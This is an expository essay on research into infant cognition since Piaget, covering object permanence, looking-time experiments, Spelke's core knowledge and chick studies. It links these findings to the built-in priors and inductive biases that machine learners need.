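# What research on infant cognition after Piaget implies about built-in structure for learning machines

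## Piaget's account of infancy and what a prior is

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) was a Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn about the world, and much of the modern research on infant thinking began as an attempt to confirm or refute him. He held that a newborn has no idea of a lasting object or of a cause outside its own activity, and that it builds these ideas over its first two years from what it senses and does. Psychologists still disagree about how much an infant has to build. Designers of learning machines face a similar question, because a machine that learns from data must also start with some built-in structure.

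### Schemes, assimilation and accommodation

Piaget's evidence about infancy came from his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. He took notes by the crib, and when he had a question about their ordinary play, he ran a small experiment. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*, list the obvious objections: a tiny sample, parents judging their own children, no second observer and no statistics. They also point out that independent investigators who looked for the same behaviour have generally found it.

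Piaget called the span from birth to about age two the "sensorimotor period" because he thought that an infant's intelligence consists of sensing and moving, with no thought behind them until near the end of the period. The basic unit of this intelligence is the scheme, a pattern of action such as sucking or grasping that the infant can repeat and apply to new things. Piaget called it assimilation when an infant uses a scheme it already has on an object, as when a baby sucks a blanket, and accommodation when the infant changes the scheme because the object does not fit.

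Laurent's feeding shows both. On his second day he made sucking movements between meals with nothing in his mouth, sometimes so soon after a feed that hunger was unlikely to be the cause. Piaget concluded that a scheme tends to exercise itself, and that the infant looks for things to exercise it on. On the third day Laurent groped for the nipple on the wrong side as well as the correct one. By the twelfth he turned at once to the side where his cheek had touched the breast, and by the twenty-sixth he also raised his head to reach it. Newborns turn sideways towards a touch on the cheek by reflex, so some of this is not learning. The upward movement is better evidence that Laurent had adjusted his search.

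In his conclusion, Piaget (1955) compared the youngest infants to "a solipsist who is unaware of himself as subject". In his view, the infant knows things only as part of its own actions, and it does not know that the actions are its own. The infant comes to distinguish objects from itself only as its schemes multiply and connect, so that it can look at what it grasps and grasp what it hears.

### The search for hidden objects

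Babies smile at familiar faces at five or six weeks. Piaget (1954), in *The Construction Of Reality In The Child*, argued that this does not show they think of those faces as lasting things, because an infant may recognise only its own reaction, the familiar way it carries out an action. When Jacqueline, not yet three months old, kept looking towards the spot where her mother had left her view, he thought she might simply have been prolonging the act of looking. He would credit an infant with object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight, only if the infant did something new to recover an object that had vanished.

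By this test the idea arrives in steps. The ages below are Ginsburg and Opper's and are rough. Piaget cared about the order.

| Stage | Age | What the infant does when an object vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birth to 1 month | Gropes for the nipple by reflex |
| 2 | 1 to 4 months | Keeps looking towards the place where the object went |
| 3 | 4 to 10 months | Looks for a dropped object where it should land; retrieves a partly covered toy but ignores a fully covered one |
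| 4 | 10 to 12 months | Lifts a cover to get a hidden toy, but may return to an earlier hiding place |
| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Searches where it last saw the object go; fails if the object moved unseen |
| 6 | 18 months to 2 years | Works out movements that it did not see |

In the best-known failure, seven-month-old Jacqueline was reaching for a plastic duck when it slid behind a fold in her sheet, and she stopped. As Willyard (2020) retells it, Piaget then held the duck out to her and plainly moved it under the sheet, but she still did not look for it.

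The failure at stage 4 is stranger, because by then the infant can search. Piaget sat Jacqueline, at ten months, on a mattress and twice hid her toy parrot under the left side of the mattress, at a place he labelled A. She found it both times. Then he slowly moved the parrot to the right side, B, as she watched, and hid it there. She turned to her left and looked under A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and the procedure the A-not-B task.

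Piaget took the error as a sign that the object was not yet fully an object to the infant. He thought Jacqueline still treated the parrot as part of an action that had worked, reaching under the left side of the mattress, so she repeated the action when the parrot vanished. Johnson (2020), in *Object Concept*, describes a similar case. One of Piaget's daughters, at 15 months, saw her father in the garden, but when someone asked her where papa was, she pointed to his office window, as if there were a different papa in each place.

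The A-not-B error is well established. Gratch and Landers (1971), in *Stage IV of Piaget's Theory of Infant's Object Concepts*, followed 13 infants from six months to about a year and saw the sequence that Piaget had described, and Johnson counts hundreds of successful replications with infants of 8 to 12 months. Piaget's explanation of the error is much less certain. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, note that infants err more when they must wait a few seconds before reaching, which should make no difference if the error comes from their idea of an object. Infants even make the error when the toy is uncovered at B. Later explanations therefore cite memory, the habit of reaching to A, or the experimenter's own signals.

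### Why no learner can do without a prior

While Piaget kept hiding the parrot at A, Jacqueline could succeed equally well by looking where she had last found it or where it had last disappeared. These two rules led to different places only when he hid it at B. Adults find the second rule so natural that they hardly notice choosing it, but Jacqueline's success at A gave her no reason to prefer it.

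A learner's prior is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the data. In Bayesian models, which treat learning as revising probabilities by Bayes' rule, the prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, inductive bias, for a learner's preferences among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, whatever their source. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defines this bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

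A small calculation shows why nobody can remove bias from a learner, even though the word sounds like a defect. Suppose a learner must predict which bath toys float from three yes/no facts about each toy: whether it is wooden, whether it is hollow and whether it is small. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of toy. A rule assigns "floats" or "sinks" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

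Now let the learner try seven of the eight kinds, all but the small, hollow, wooden one. Every toy that is wooden or hollow floats, and the others sink. Each result halves the number of rules still standing, from 256 to 128 and so on, and after seven results two remain:

- A toy floats if it is wooden or hollow.
- A toy floats if it is wooden or hollow, unless it is small, wooden and hollow, in which case it sinks.

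The two remaining rules both fit the seven toys the learner has seen, but they make opposite predictions about the eighth. At every earlier step too, exactly half of the surviving rules predict that any given untried toy will float, and half that it will sink. A learner that gives all 256 rules equal probability therefore puts the chance of floating at 50 per cent for the first toy, and still at 50 per cent for the eighth after seeing the other seven. Equal weighting is also a prior, and it makes it impossible to learn anything about untried toys from the ones already seen.

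Mitchell made this argument in 1980. A learner with no preference beyond consistency with the data can only look up the cases it has stored. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because real problems are far larger than this one. With 20 yes/no facts there are over a million kinds of toy, and the number of possible rules runs to more than 315,000 digits. Any real learner sees a small fraction of the cases and has to guess the rest.

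A stronger prior lets a learner choose a rule from fewer examples, but it can exclude the right rule. A learner that can consider only rules about a single fact, such as "hollow toys float" or "small toys sink", has six rules to choose from, and three well-chosen toys are enough to pick one. But in this bathtub floating depends on two facts, so the learner will quickly settle on a wrong rule and can never represent the right one.

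A learner could choose between rules by preferring the simpler one, but which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to write them, so the learner needs some vocabulary before it can begin. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Both descriptions fit the evidence perfectly, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Yet someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

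### Five places to put structure

A prior can be built into at least five parts of a learner, and it need not be a belief. Arguments about "innate knowledge" often go wrong because the two sides are talking about different parts.

A prior is most literal when it is representational content, meaning that the learner starts with a representation of something in the world. Nativists about objects, as Johnson describes them, think that human infants start out understanding that objects are solid and persist when hidden. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 to converse about toy blocks, is a clear case among machines. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes how it worked from an internal model of the blocks, with their positions and properties, and a simple physics, all of which Winograd had programmed in.

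A learner's architecture, meaning how its parts connect and what they can hold, contains no statement about the world, but it still affects which hypotheses the learner favors. Marcus trained a simple neural network, a multilayer perceptron, to copy binary numbers, and showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. It copied 1010 correctly, but when given 1111 it returned 1110. People who see a few such pairs conclude that the output repeats the input, and they copy 1111 as 1111. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first three, then write 0" fit the training data equally well. The network followed the second rule because each of its output units learns its own connections, so what it learned about the other digits didn't carry over to the last one, which had always been 0. Memory span has a comparable effect in infants. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the first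 24 months*, report that 12-month-olds can cope with delays of up to ten seconds in tasks of this sort. A learner with so short a memory will find some regularities and miss others, regardless of its beliefs.

The learning objective determines what counts as an error, and errors drive the learner to change. Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and training adjusts the model's connections when the prediction is poor. Jacqueline's behaviour at nine months was similar. She liked grape juice, which came in a glass, and disliked soup, which came in a bowl. At first she watched where the spoon came from before opening or closing her mouth, and two days later she could tell by the sound. An infant that corrects its expectations when they fail would learn this without built-in knowledge of spoons.

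A learner that chooses its own experience can look for cases that distinguish between rival rules. At ten months, Laurent lay on his back and repeatedly dropped a celluloid swan, changing the position of his arm. When it landed somewhere new, he dropped it there two or three more times. The Go program that DeepMind, an AI company, described in 2017 produced its own experience by playing against itself. DeepMind presented it as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, but the program started with some built-in structure, because DeepMind had supplied the rules of Go and a network suited to a square board.

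That leaves reward, which determines which outcomes the learner works to obtain. If an infant turns its head and gets milk, it will make that turn again. For DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, the reward was the game score. Reward differs from the learning objective, though the two are easy to confuse. One can keep the same method of adjustment, "do more of what is rewarded", and completely change what is rewarded.

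### Nativism and empiricism

If every learner needs a prior, the debate over whether the mind starts as a blank slate cannot be about whether anything is innate. The empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms" (quoted in Margolis and Laurence, *In Defense of Nativism*). His opponent Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued for inborn knowledge of grammar, agreed that no rational person denies innate structure (King, 2024, *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*).

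Margolis and Laurence locate the disagreement between nativists and empiricists in the acquisition base, the psychological systems that explain how a mind acquires everything else and that are not themselves learned. Nativists hold that this base contains much structure specific to particular subjects, such as one system for learning about faces and another for learning grammar. Empiricists hold that it contains little or no such structure, and that a few general-purpose systems support learning in every subject. The two sides therefore disagree about how many systems there are and whether those systems are specialised. There is a continuum of positions between them, and someone can be a nativist about objects and an empiricist about cooking. Nativists can also accept that learning is important, because they think specialised systems make it possible.

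Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, applies the definition to machines, calling a system nativist if its initial state has features specific to a domain and empiricist if all its initial features are general. Built-in biases alone therefore don't make a system nativist. King discusses critics who hold that neural networks refute empiricism because they work only with such biases, but the bath toys show that every learner needs them, so by this argument any learner would refute empiricism. What matters is how specialised the biases are, which is a matter of degree. Many image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same connections at every position in a picture, so they detect a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. This is partly built-in knowledge of vision, since it suits pictures very well, but it also suits sound.

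Piaget belongs nearer the empiricist pole, though he rejected both nativism and empiricism as he knew them. He wrote that the object concept is "far from being innate or given readymade in experience". In his account, the infant starts with reflexes, a drive to use them and the capacity to adjust them. The same two processes, assimilation and accommodation, then have to produce the concepts of objects, space, causality and time. Because the theory relies so heavily on the infant's own actions, it makes the testable prediction that babies still too young to reach for things and handle them should show no sign of expecting a hidden object to persist.

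## What infants' looking times show about what they know

Piaget's prediction about babies too young to handle things was hard to test while researchers accepted only searching by hand as a sign of object permanence. A baby that can't yet lift a cloth will fail such a test regardless of what it expects to find underneath. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower instead watched babies' eyes as objects passed behind screens, and concluded that they had object permanence by five months. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) recounts that other researchers found flaws in his experiments or could not reproduce them. Most of the evidence since then has come from a simpler measure, how long a baby looks.

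### Habituation and the partly hidden rod

If an experimenter shows a baby the same display repeatedly, the baby usually looks at it for less and less time, which psychologists call habituation. A new display usually brings the looking time back up, and the more different it seems to adults, the longer babies tend to look. An experimenter can therefore find out which of two new displays a baby treats as the bigger change.

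Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used habituation to find out what babies see when a block hides the middle of a rod. Their first experiment had 32 infants, averaging just under four months old. Half watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block, with only its ends in view. Each showing ended when the baby looked away for two seconds. The showings continued until the baby's total looking time over three consecutive showings was at most half the total for the first three.

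The experimenters then took the block away and showed the baby two things in turn: a whole rod, and two short rods with a gap where the block had been. The baby should find the broken rod more novel if it had seen the two ends as parts of one rod, and the whole rod more novel if it had seen two short pieces. As a baseline, the other 16 infants had watched a display in which only the top end moved, which adults don't see as a single rod.

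A second experiment, with 48 infants of about the same age, used rods that stood still. The table shows how much longer each group looked at the two test rods than at the last habituation display.

| What the infants saw first | Extra looking at whole rod (seconds) | Extra looking at broken rod (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
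| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still whole rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Still broken rod in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

When the ends moved together, the babies then looked much longer at the broken rod than at the whole one. Nearly all of this difference came from the first time they saw each test rod. When the rod stood still, they showed no preference, although its ends lined up and had the same colour. They had not ignored the still rod, though, because in a third experiment babies who had watched it looked longer at two pieces separated by a gap wider than the block than at a whole rod. Kellman and Spelke concluded that babies see a still rod as continuing behind the block, but have no definite impression of how.

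This was hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that infants come to perceive whole objects by coordinating their own actions. It was equally hard to reconcile with the Gestalt psychologists' view that people naturally see the simplest and most regular shape, since a straight line is one of the simplest shapes.

### The rotating screen

The ends of the rod stayed in view throughout. To study objects that were completely hidden, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, added an impossible event to the habituation procedure. Violation of expectation, as psychologists call the resulting method, compares infants' responses to a possible and an impossible event. The experiment went as follows:

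1. A baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen with a hinge at its base. The screen swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and back again. The baby watched this until it habituated.
2. The experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and let the baby see it.
3. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down.
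4. In the impossible event, the screen went on through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone. It then swung back to reveal the box, standing where it had been.

The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror and a second stage, identical except that it had no box. They could swap one stage for the other by switching the lights, without adults noticing.

The babies had already grown tired of the full swing, so a baby that had forgotten the box should look longer at the shorter swing, which was new. A baby that still expected the box to be there, and to be solid, should look longer at the full swing.

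The 21 infants, whose average age was five months and 12 days, looked longer at the impossible event. They did so on all three pairs of test trials, regardless of which event came first. If infants had no preference, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

To check whether infants simply prefer large swings, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 more infants of the same age with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers also analysed the two experiments separately and did not directly test whether the preference was larger in one than in the other.

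In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger babies. The 4½-month-olds also looked longer at the impossible event. Among the 3½-month-olds, only those who had habituated quickly did.

### Babies who look longer but do not search

These results suggest that a five-month-old knows there is a box behind a screen, which is hard to reconcile with older babies' failure to search for hidden toys. Jacqueline gave up on her plastic duck at seven months, and infants generally leave a covered toy alone until about nine months. As Baillargeon and colleagues point out, infants at this stage can lift a cloth and can grasp a toy, but they don't lift a cloth to get the toy under it.

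Forgetting is a poor explanation for young infants' failure to search for hidden objects, because the screen hid the box for up to ten seconds at a time and few search tasks require infants to remember for longer. Baillargeon and colleagues suspected instead that young infants can't yet combine two actions into a plan. Others have since argued that infants' mental representation of the hidden object is too weak to guide a reach.

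The gap between infants' results in looking studies and their results on other tests doesn't always close at nine months. Paulus (2022) notes in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that children several years old sometimes fail search and verbal tests of knowledge that researchers have attributed to infants based on looking studies.

### From a longer look to a hidden box

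Looking and searching point in different directions, so a good deal depends on how far the looking can be trusted. Getting from "infants look longer" to "infants expect the box to persist" takes three premises:

1. Infants reliably look longer at impossible events.
2. They don't do so merely because of how new or familiar the events look.
3. They do so because they represent the hidden object.

Twenty-one infants is a small sample, and critics have long suspected that small, noisy experiments produced much of this literature. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. On average, the infants looked about two seconds, or 25 per cent, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. This effect is small, at 0.29 of a standard deviation, but it is about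 the same size as the effect of showing infants something that simply looks new (0.24). Sixty-two of the 76 studies found a difference in the predicted direction.

The true effect may be smaller, because researchers and journals tend to publish positive results. One of Kunin and colleagues' tests found signs of such bias and another did not. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to between 0.17 and 0.23, still clearly above zero. The sample also doesn't include the 1985 screen experiment, and most of its studies concern people and other agents rather than objects, although the effect was no different for objects. It omits some papers in which infants looked longer at the expected event, because those papers lacked the necessary figures. The average effect is still hard to attribute to chance, but a single experiment with twenty babies is weak evidence when the effect is this small.

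### Novelty and familiarity

Novelty alone can't explain the screen result, since the impossible swing was the familiar one, but a preference for the familiar might. Babies often prefer to keep looking at something until they have taken it in, and only then turn to new things. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which 3½-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of looking at it and a new one after 30. If the babies in the screen experiment had not finished taking in the full swing, they would have looked longer at it whether or not the box was there.

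Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling tested this idea on 36 infants in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (2000). They habituated some to the full swing with no box, some to the short swing that stopped at the box, and some to the full swing that seemed to pass through the box. All the infants then saw these three events and a short swing with no box. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for new and familiar events determined how long the infants looked. Cashon and Cohen raised a similar objection, also in 2000.

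Margoni and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, a co-inventor of the method, reply that babies still absorbed in the full swing should have preferred it even when the box stood to one side, and the control group as a whole did not. They also point to experiments with no habituation phase, where no event has had time to become familiar. In one of these, 4½-month-olds looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

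The best evidence on this point comes from Kunin and colleagues, who had data on individual infants. In 21 of the studies, every infant saw the first display a fixed number of times, so only some had habituated by the time of the test. The effect was the same size in both groups, whereas it should have been larger in the infants who had not habituated if unfinished looking explained it. The infants who had habituated did, however, look more at things that were merely new. The two kinds of looking therefore seem to have at least partly different causes. Kunin and colleagues suggest that computer models of infants, many of which treat surprise as an error in prediction, should represent the two separately.

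That result also weakens one of the defenders' arguments. Margoni and colleagues emphasize that, at 3½ months, only infants who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible swing, the opposite of what the familiarity explanation predicts. But across the larger sample, the speed of habituation made no difference, so the pattern may be specific to that experiment.

Nobody has ruled out a perceptual explanation of the original screen results. In 2006 Schöner and Thelen published a computer simulation of infants' looking that used only activation and inhibition, with no concept of an object. As Paulus describes it, the simulation reproduced the findings of 1985 and 1987 and predicted some order effects that had puzzled researchers. This does not prove that babies work the same way, but it does mean that the case for object permanence has to rest on a range of experiments rather than on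 the screen results alone.

### Does the looking depend on the hidden object?

In one of the most useful of those experiments, babies of 5½ months watched a tall toy rabbit and a short one pass behind a screen. The experimenters then cut a window high in the screen. The short rabbit could pass below the window unseen, but the tall one should have appeared in it and did not. The babies looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit.

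Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker proposed in 1997 that the babies were attending only to a thin strip of the scene, level with the rabbit's face. For the tall rabbit, this strip now contained part of a window, which was new, while for the short rabbit it looked the same as before.

Another group of babies first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, as well as two short ones. That hint lets an adult explain the trick as one rabbit going in and a different one coming out. These babies looked equally long at the two trips. The window was just as new to them, so the thin-strip explanation predicts that they should still have looked longer at the tall rabbit's trip. It is hard to see why the hint would matter unless the babies were keeping track of what was behind the screen.

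The hint also helps with an objection that the psychologist Marshall Haith raised in 1998. He argued that researchers should rule out every perceptual explanation before they credit infants with thought, and that babies who watch a strange event may feel only a vague unease, without knowing what is wrong. But Margoni and colleagues point out that babies don't react to strangeness as such. Six-month-olds looked longer when a box vanished from behind a screen if they had seen that it was inert, but not if they had seen it move by itself. The disappearance was the same in both cases, but only the self-moving box could have left on its own.

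Haith's demand to exclude every perceptual explanation is harder to meet, because a critic can always think of another one. Margoni and colleagues answer that only a few are plausible, given what is known about how babies take in a scene. Their answer seems fair for the thin-strip explanation, which assumes that a baby never glances up at a large new window, even while the rabbit is out of sight.

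Paulus would drop the method altogether. He objects to inferring surprise from looking, and knowledge from surprise. People also stare at things out of fear, desire or disgust, and a baby can't explain why it is staring. Staring is also not the only response to an odd event. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites research in which infants smiled and laughed when people did unusual but possible things. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (2022), Perez and Feigenson address the related worry that impossible events just make babies more excited in general. They argue that the babies are trying to work out what happened.

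Paulus's most damaging point is that if infants seem to know something when they look but not when they act, defenders can always say the action task was too demanding. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why a baby that has an expectation might still look equally long at both events. The events may have moved too fast, there may have been too many trials, or the baby may have been tired or ill at ease in the laboratory. Any of these could be true, but together they make it very easy to explain away a negative result, and a researcher who counts only the positive ones will credit infants with too much knowledge. Researchers can avoid this by predicting when the effect should disappear, as the rabbit experimenters did with their hint.

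Even then, looking times give only a yes-or-no answer. Margoni and colleagues concede that a difference in looking twice as large doesn't mean the infant is twice as surprised, or twice as sure. Paulus's criticisms also apply with more force to elaborate scenes, which require more assumptions than a box behind a screen. In one test of whether infants understand false beliefs, a toy slice of watermelon moves from box to box by itself, and the researchers must assume that this odd movement isn't what holds the baby's attention.

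In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does not control eye and head movements at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. If so, a newborn's gaze would reveal nothing about thinking in the cortex, and researchers could not assume that infants and adults think about objects in the same way. In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply that the cortex may influence the eyes weakly from the start and more strongly later.

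The dispute affects newborns more than the infants in the screen experiment, since Blumberg and Adolph put the beginning of cortical influence at three to six months. The dispute is also about where in the brain a process happens, and a process outside the cortex could still keep track of a hidden object. Spelke (2024) accepts a similar idea in *Précis of What Babies Know*. Newborns see a partly hidden rod as whole only if it moves in rapid jumps, as if under a strobe light, which she takes as a sign that a structure below the cortex is responsible.

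### What changes in Piaget's account

The looking experiments make it likely that by five months, and perhaps by three and a half, infants have some expectation that hidden objects persist, well before they begin to search for them. This expectation may be limited, since a baby can register that a box should have stopped a screen without being able to use that knowledge to get a toy. Piaget's description of how search develops has survived almost intact, but the view that search marks the beginning of object permanence has changed.

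It is less clear whether infants need to act on objects before they can understand that hidden ones still exist. They evidently don't need to have searched for hidden things successfully. But five-month-olds can already reach for things they can see, so they have had some practice with objects. Three-month-olds cannot, which makes the result at three and a half months a better test of Piaget's theory. But that result is also the least reliable of the screen results, since only some of the babies showed it.

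Piaget also counted looking as a kind of action, and a four-month-old baby has spent hundreds of hours doing it. The baby has watched people leave the room and come back, and seen its own hands pass in front of things. It could have learned that objects persist without ever picking one up. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result at a given age provides little evidence of how infants acquired the expectation.

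## Core knowledge and the case that it is innate

Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who worked on both the rod and the screen experiments, thinks infants expect hidden objects to persist even before they have seen any, rather than learning this by watching. In her theory, infants start with a few specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge, and use them to learn everything else. That makes her a nativist, though the systems she proposes contain much less than an adult knows about the same subjects.

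### Six systems

Spelke proposes six systems. The table lists what each one represents and, for five of them, something infants fail to do with it.

| System | What it represents | A limit in infants |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Bodies that hold together, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another | At ten months, a difference in shape does not lead infants to expect two objects |
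| Places | Distances and directions of the surfaces around a navigator | Disoriented toddlers ignore landmarks |
| Number | Roughly how many things are in a set | Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Geometry | The forms of kinds of things, perhaps especially plants | Least studied of the six |
| Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently to reach goals | Newborns watch a moving hen as readily as a moving person |
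| Social beings | Beings that share attention and feelings and form lasting bonds | Infants do not understand the offer of an object until about ten months |

All six systems are supposed to share several properties. They are abstract, so the object system applies equally to a car and a grape. They lie between perception and belief. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of a box that no one has touched. Humans share them with other animals, and they stay the same throughout life.

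Experiments on how animals and people find their bearings illustrate several of these properties. Rats that had seen where food was in a rectangular room, and were then disoriented, searched in corners with the right arrangement of long and short walls. They ignored a white wall that distinguished the correct corner. Toddlers of 18 months did the same, ignoring brightly coloured walls and toys. Adults do use a coloured wall, but in a bare room many said they had guessed, even though they had searched only in corners that fitted the room's shape.

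Spelke thinks the shared properties occur together for evolutionary reasons. A system inherited from a remote ancestor has to suit descendants that live in very different places, so it can't represent anything as specific as coconuts. It also has to keep working whatever the animal comes to believe. This is a reasonable argument about evolution, but each system still needs its own evidence, which by her account is clearest for objects, places and number.

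Spelke favours a model of the object system by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare the system to the physics engine of a video game. The engine stores each object's position, rough shape, mass and motion, and at every time step calculates where the objects will be next. An object hidden behind a screen stays in the calculation.

### What infants miss

Spelke relies on infants' failures as much as on their successes. A characteristic failure, called a signature limit, helps to identify a system. If rats and toddlers ignore the same obvious landmark, they are probably using the same system.

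Fei Xu and Susan Carey published the standard example for objects in 1996. Ten-month-olds watched a toy duck come out from one side of a large screen and go back, and then a child's shoe do the same on the other side. They never saw both at once. After several rounds the experimenters removed the screen to reveal either both objects or only one. An adult would be surprised to find only one, but the infants looked equally long at the two outcomes.

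Equal looking can have many causes, so the comparison conditions matter. Infants who saw the duck and the shoe looked longer during the first part than infants who saw two identical shoes, so they had noticed the difference. In a related experiment, the objects came out from behind two screens with a visible gap between them. Infants did look longer when there turned out to be only one object, since a single object could not have crossed the gap unseen. Infants therefore seem to count objects by their paths rather than their appearance.

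The result changes when infants hear the objects named. From about nine months, they expect two objects if they hear "Look, a truck" for one and "Look, a duck" for the other, but not if they hear "Look, a toy" both times. Spelke takes this as an early sign that language helps children go beyond core knowledge.

### Building exact numbers

Core number is only approximate. Six-month-olds can distinguish 4 from 8, which newborns can't, but nothing in the system represents exactly seven. The object system is exact, but it can follow only about three things at a time. Carey's account of how children get from there to real counting, which she set out in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), is the best-known theory of how core systems could give rise to a new concept. She calls the process bootstrapping, and it has three steps:

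1. A child of about two learns to recite "one, two, three, four" in order, much like a nursery rhyme, without knowing what the words mean.
2. The child learns what "one" means, and will hand over one toy when asked for one but a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later it learns "two", and then "three". The object system makes this possible, because it can keep that many individuals in mind.
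3. The child notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list. "Seven" now means one more than "six".

The final step in bootstrapping goes well beyond the child's evidence. In 2006 the psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield pointed out that a child who knows the first few number words could just as well conclude that the numbers loop back to the start, like the hours on a clock. This rule and the rule that the numbers never end both fit everything the child has seen, just as both remaining rules fit the bath toys. Bootstrapping therefore needs a prior that favours an endless list, and the object system does not supply one.

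Spelke also gives language a large role, because children can use it to combine the contents of separate systems. She cites deaf adults who grew up without a conventional language and communicate with gestures they invented. Some studies find that these adults have only a limited grasp of exact numbers. This finding fits both her account and Carey's, though these adults have also missed most of the schooling and conversation in which other people use numbers.

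### The argument from early appearance

Spelke counts a system as innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it deals with. The case that core systems are innate in this sense has four premises:

1. Infants show the ability within a few months of birth.
2. Newborns show it too, or newly hatched animals do when experimenters have controlled what they see.
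3. These newborns and hatchlings have had too little relevant experience to learn it.
4. Where the evidence comes from other animals, human infants have the same system.

*Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can move about soon after birth, notes that the first premise alone can't rule out early learning.

An ability that appears late isn't necessarily learned, either. In the 1950s and 1960s Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested kittens raised in the dark on a "visual cliff", a platform with a drop on one side and a sheet of glass over the drop. At first the kittens walked onto both sides, but within days they were avoiding the deep side, even though the glass had held them every time. Their sight had matured, and their experience on the glass should, if anything, have taught them that the deep side was safe.

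Newborns provide more direct evidence than older infants, but that evidence is limited. In *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006) showed the partly hidden rod moving in jumps to babies who were 72 hours old on average, and the babies saw it as whole. Newborns had failed earlier tests, and this result suggests they failed because they could not see the movement properly, not because they lacked the visual experience to fill in the hidden part.

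In *Early development of object unity*, Valenza and Bulf (2011) added a control with the object uncovered, and the effect disappeared. They concluded that the ability works from birth "given the right conditions". Three days leave only a little time to learn. However, an object whose ends stay in view is an easier case than one that vanishes.

As evidence that knowledge of number is innate, Spelke cites a study in which newborns heard sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables and looked longer at pictures showing the same number of objects. Since the babies had to match sounds to pictures, they could not have been comparing brightness or size. There are also hints that knowledge of agents is innate. *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) reports that newborns had no preference for an object that changed speed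 once, but did prefer one that changed speed repeatedly, as a living thing might.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Chicks make better subjects than babies for testing the second and third premises. They can walk to what they want within days of hatching, and an experimenter can control everything they see. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous object they meet and try to stay near it.

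Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, whose team included Spelke, hatched eight chicks in darkness. Each chick then spent four days in a chamber whose walls displayed one moving object in an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever hid the object. From the fifth day, two virtual screens rose from the floor in each test, and one of two things happened:

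- The object moved behind one of the screens.
- One screen slid in front of the object and then back to its own side, apparently taking the object with it.

The object stayed hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first kind of test, and seven did so in the second. By Piaget's timetable, human infants cannot work out movements they did not see until 18 months or later.

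The second test is important because a chick could pass the first by walking to where it last saw its companion, even if it didn't think the companion still existed. When the screen moved instead, the chick last saw its companion in the middle of the room, so the same rule would have sent it to the wrong place. A chick could still have succeeded by following whichever screen had covered the companion, but nothing in its four days of life had taught it to do so.

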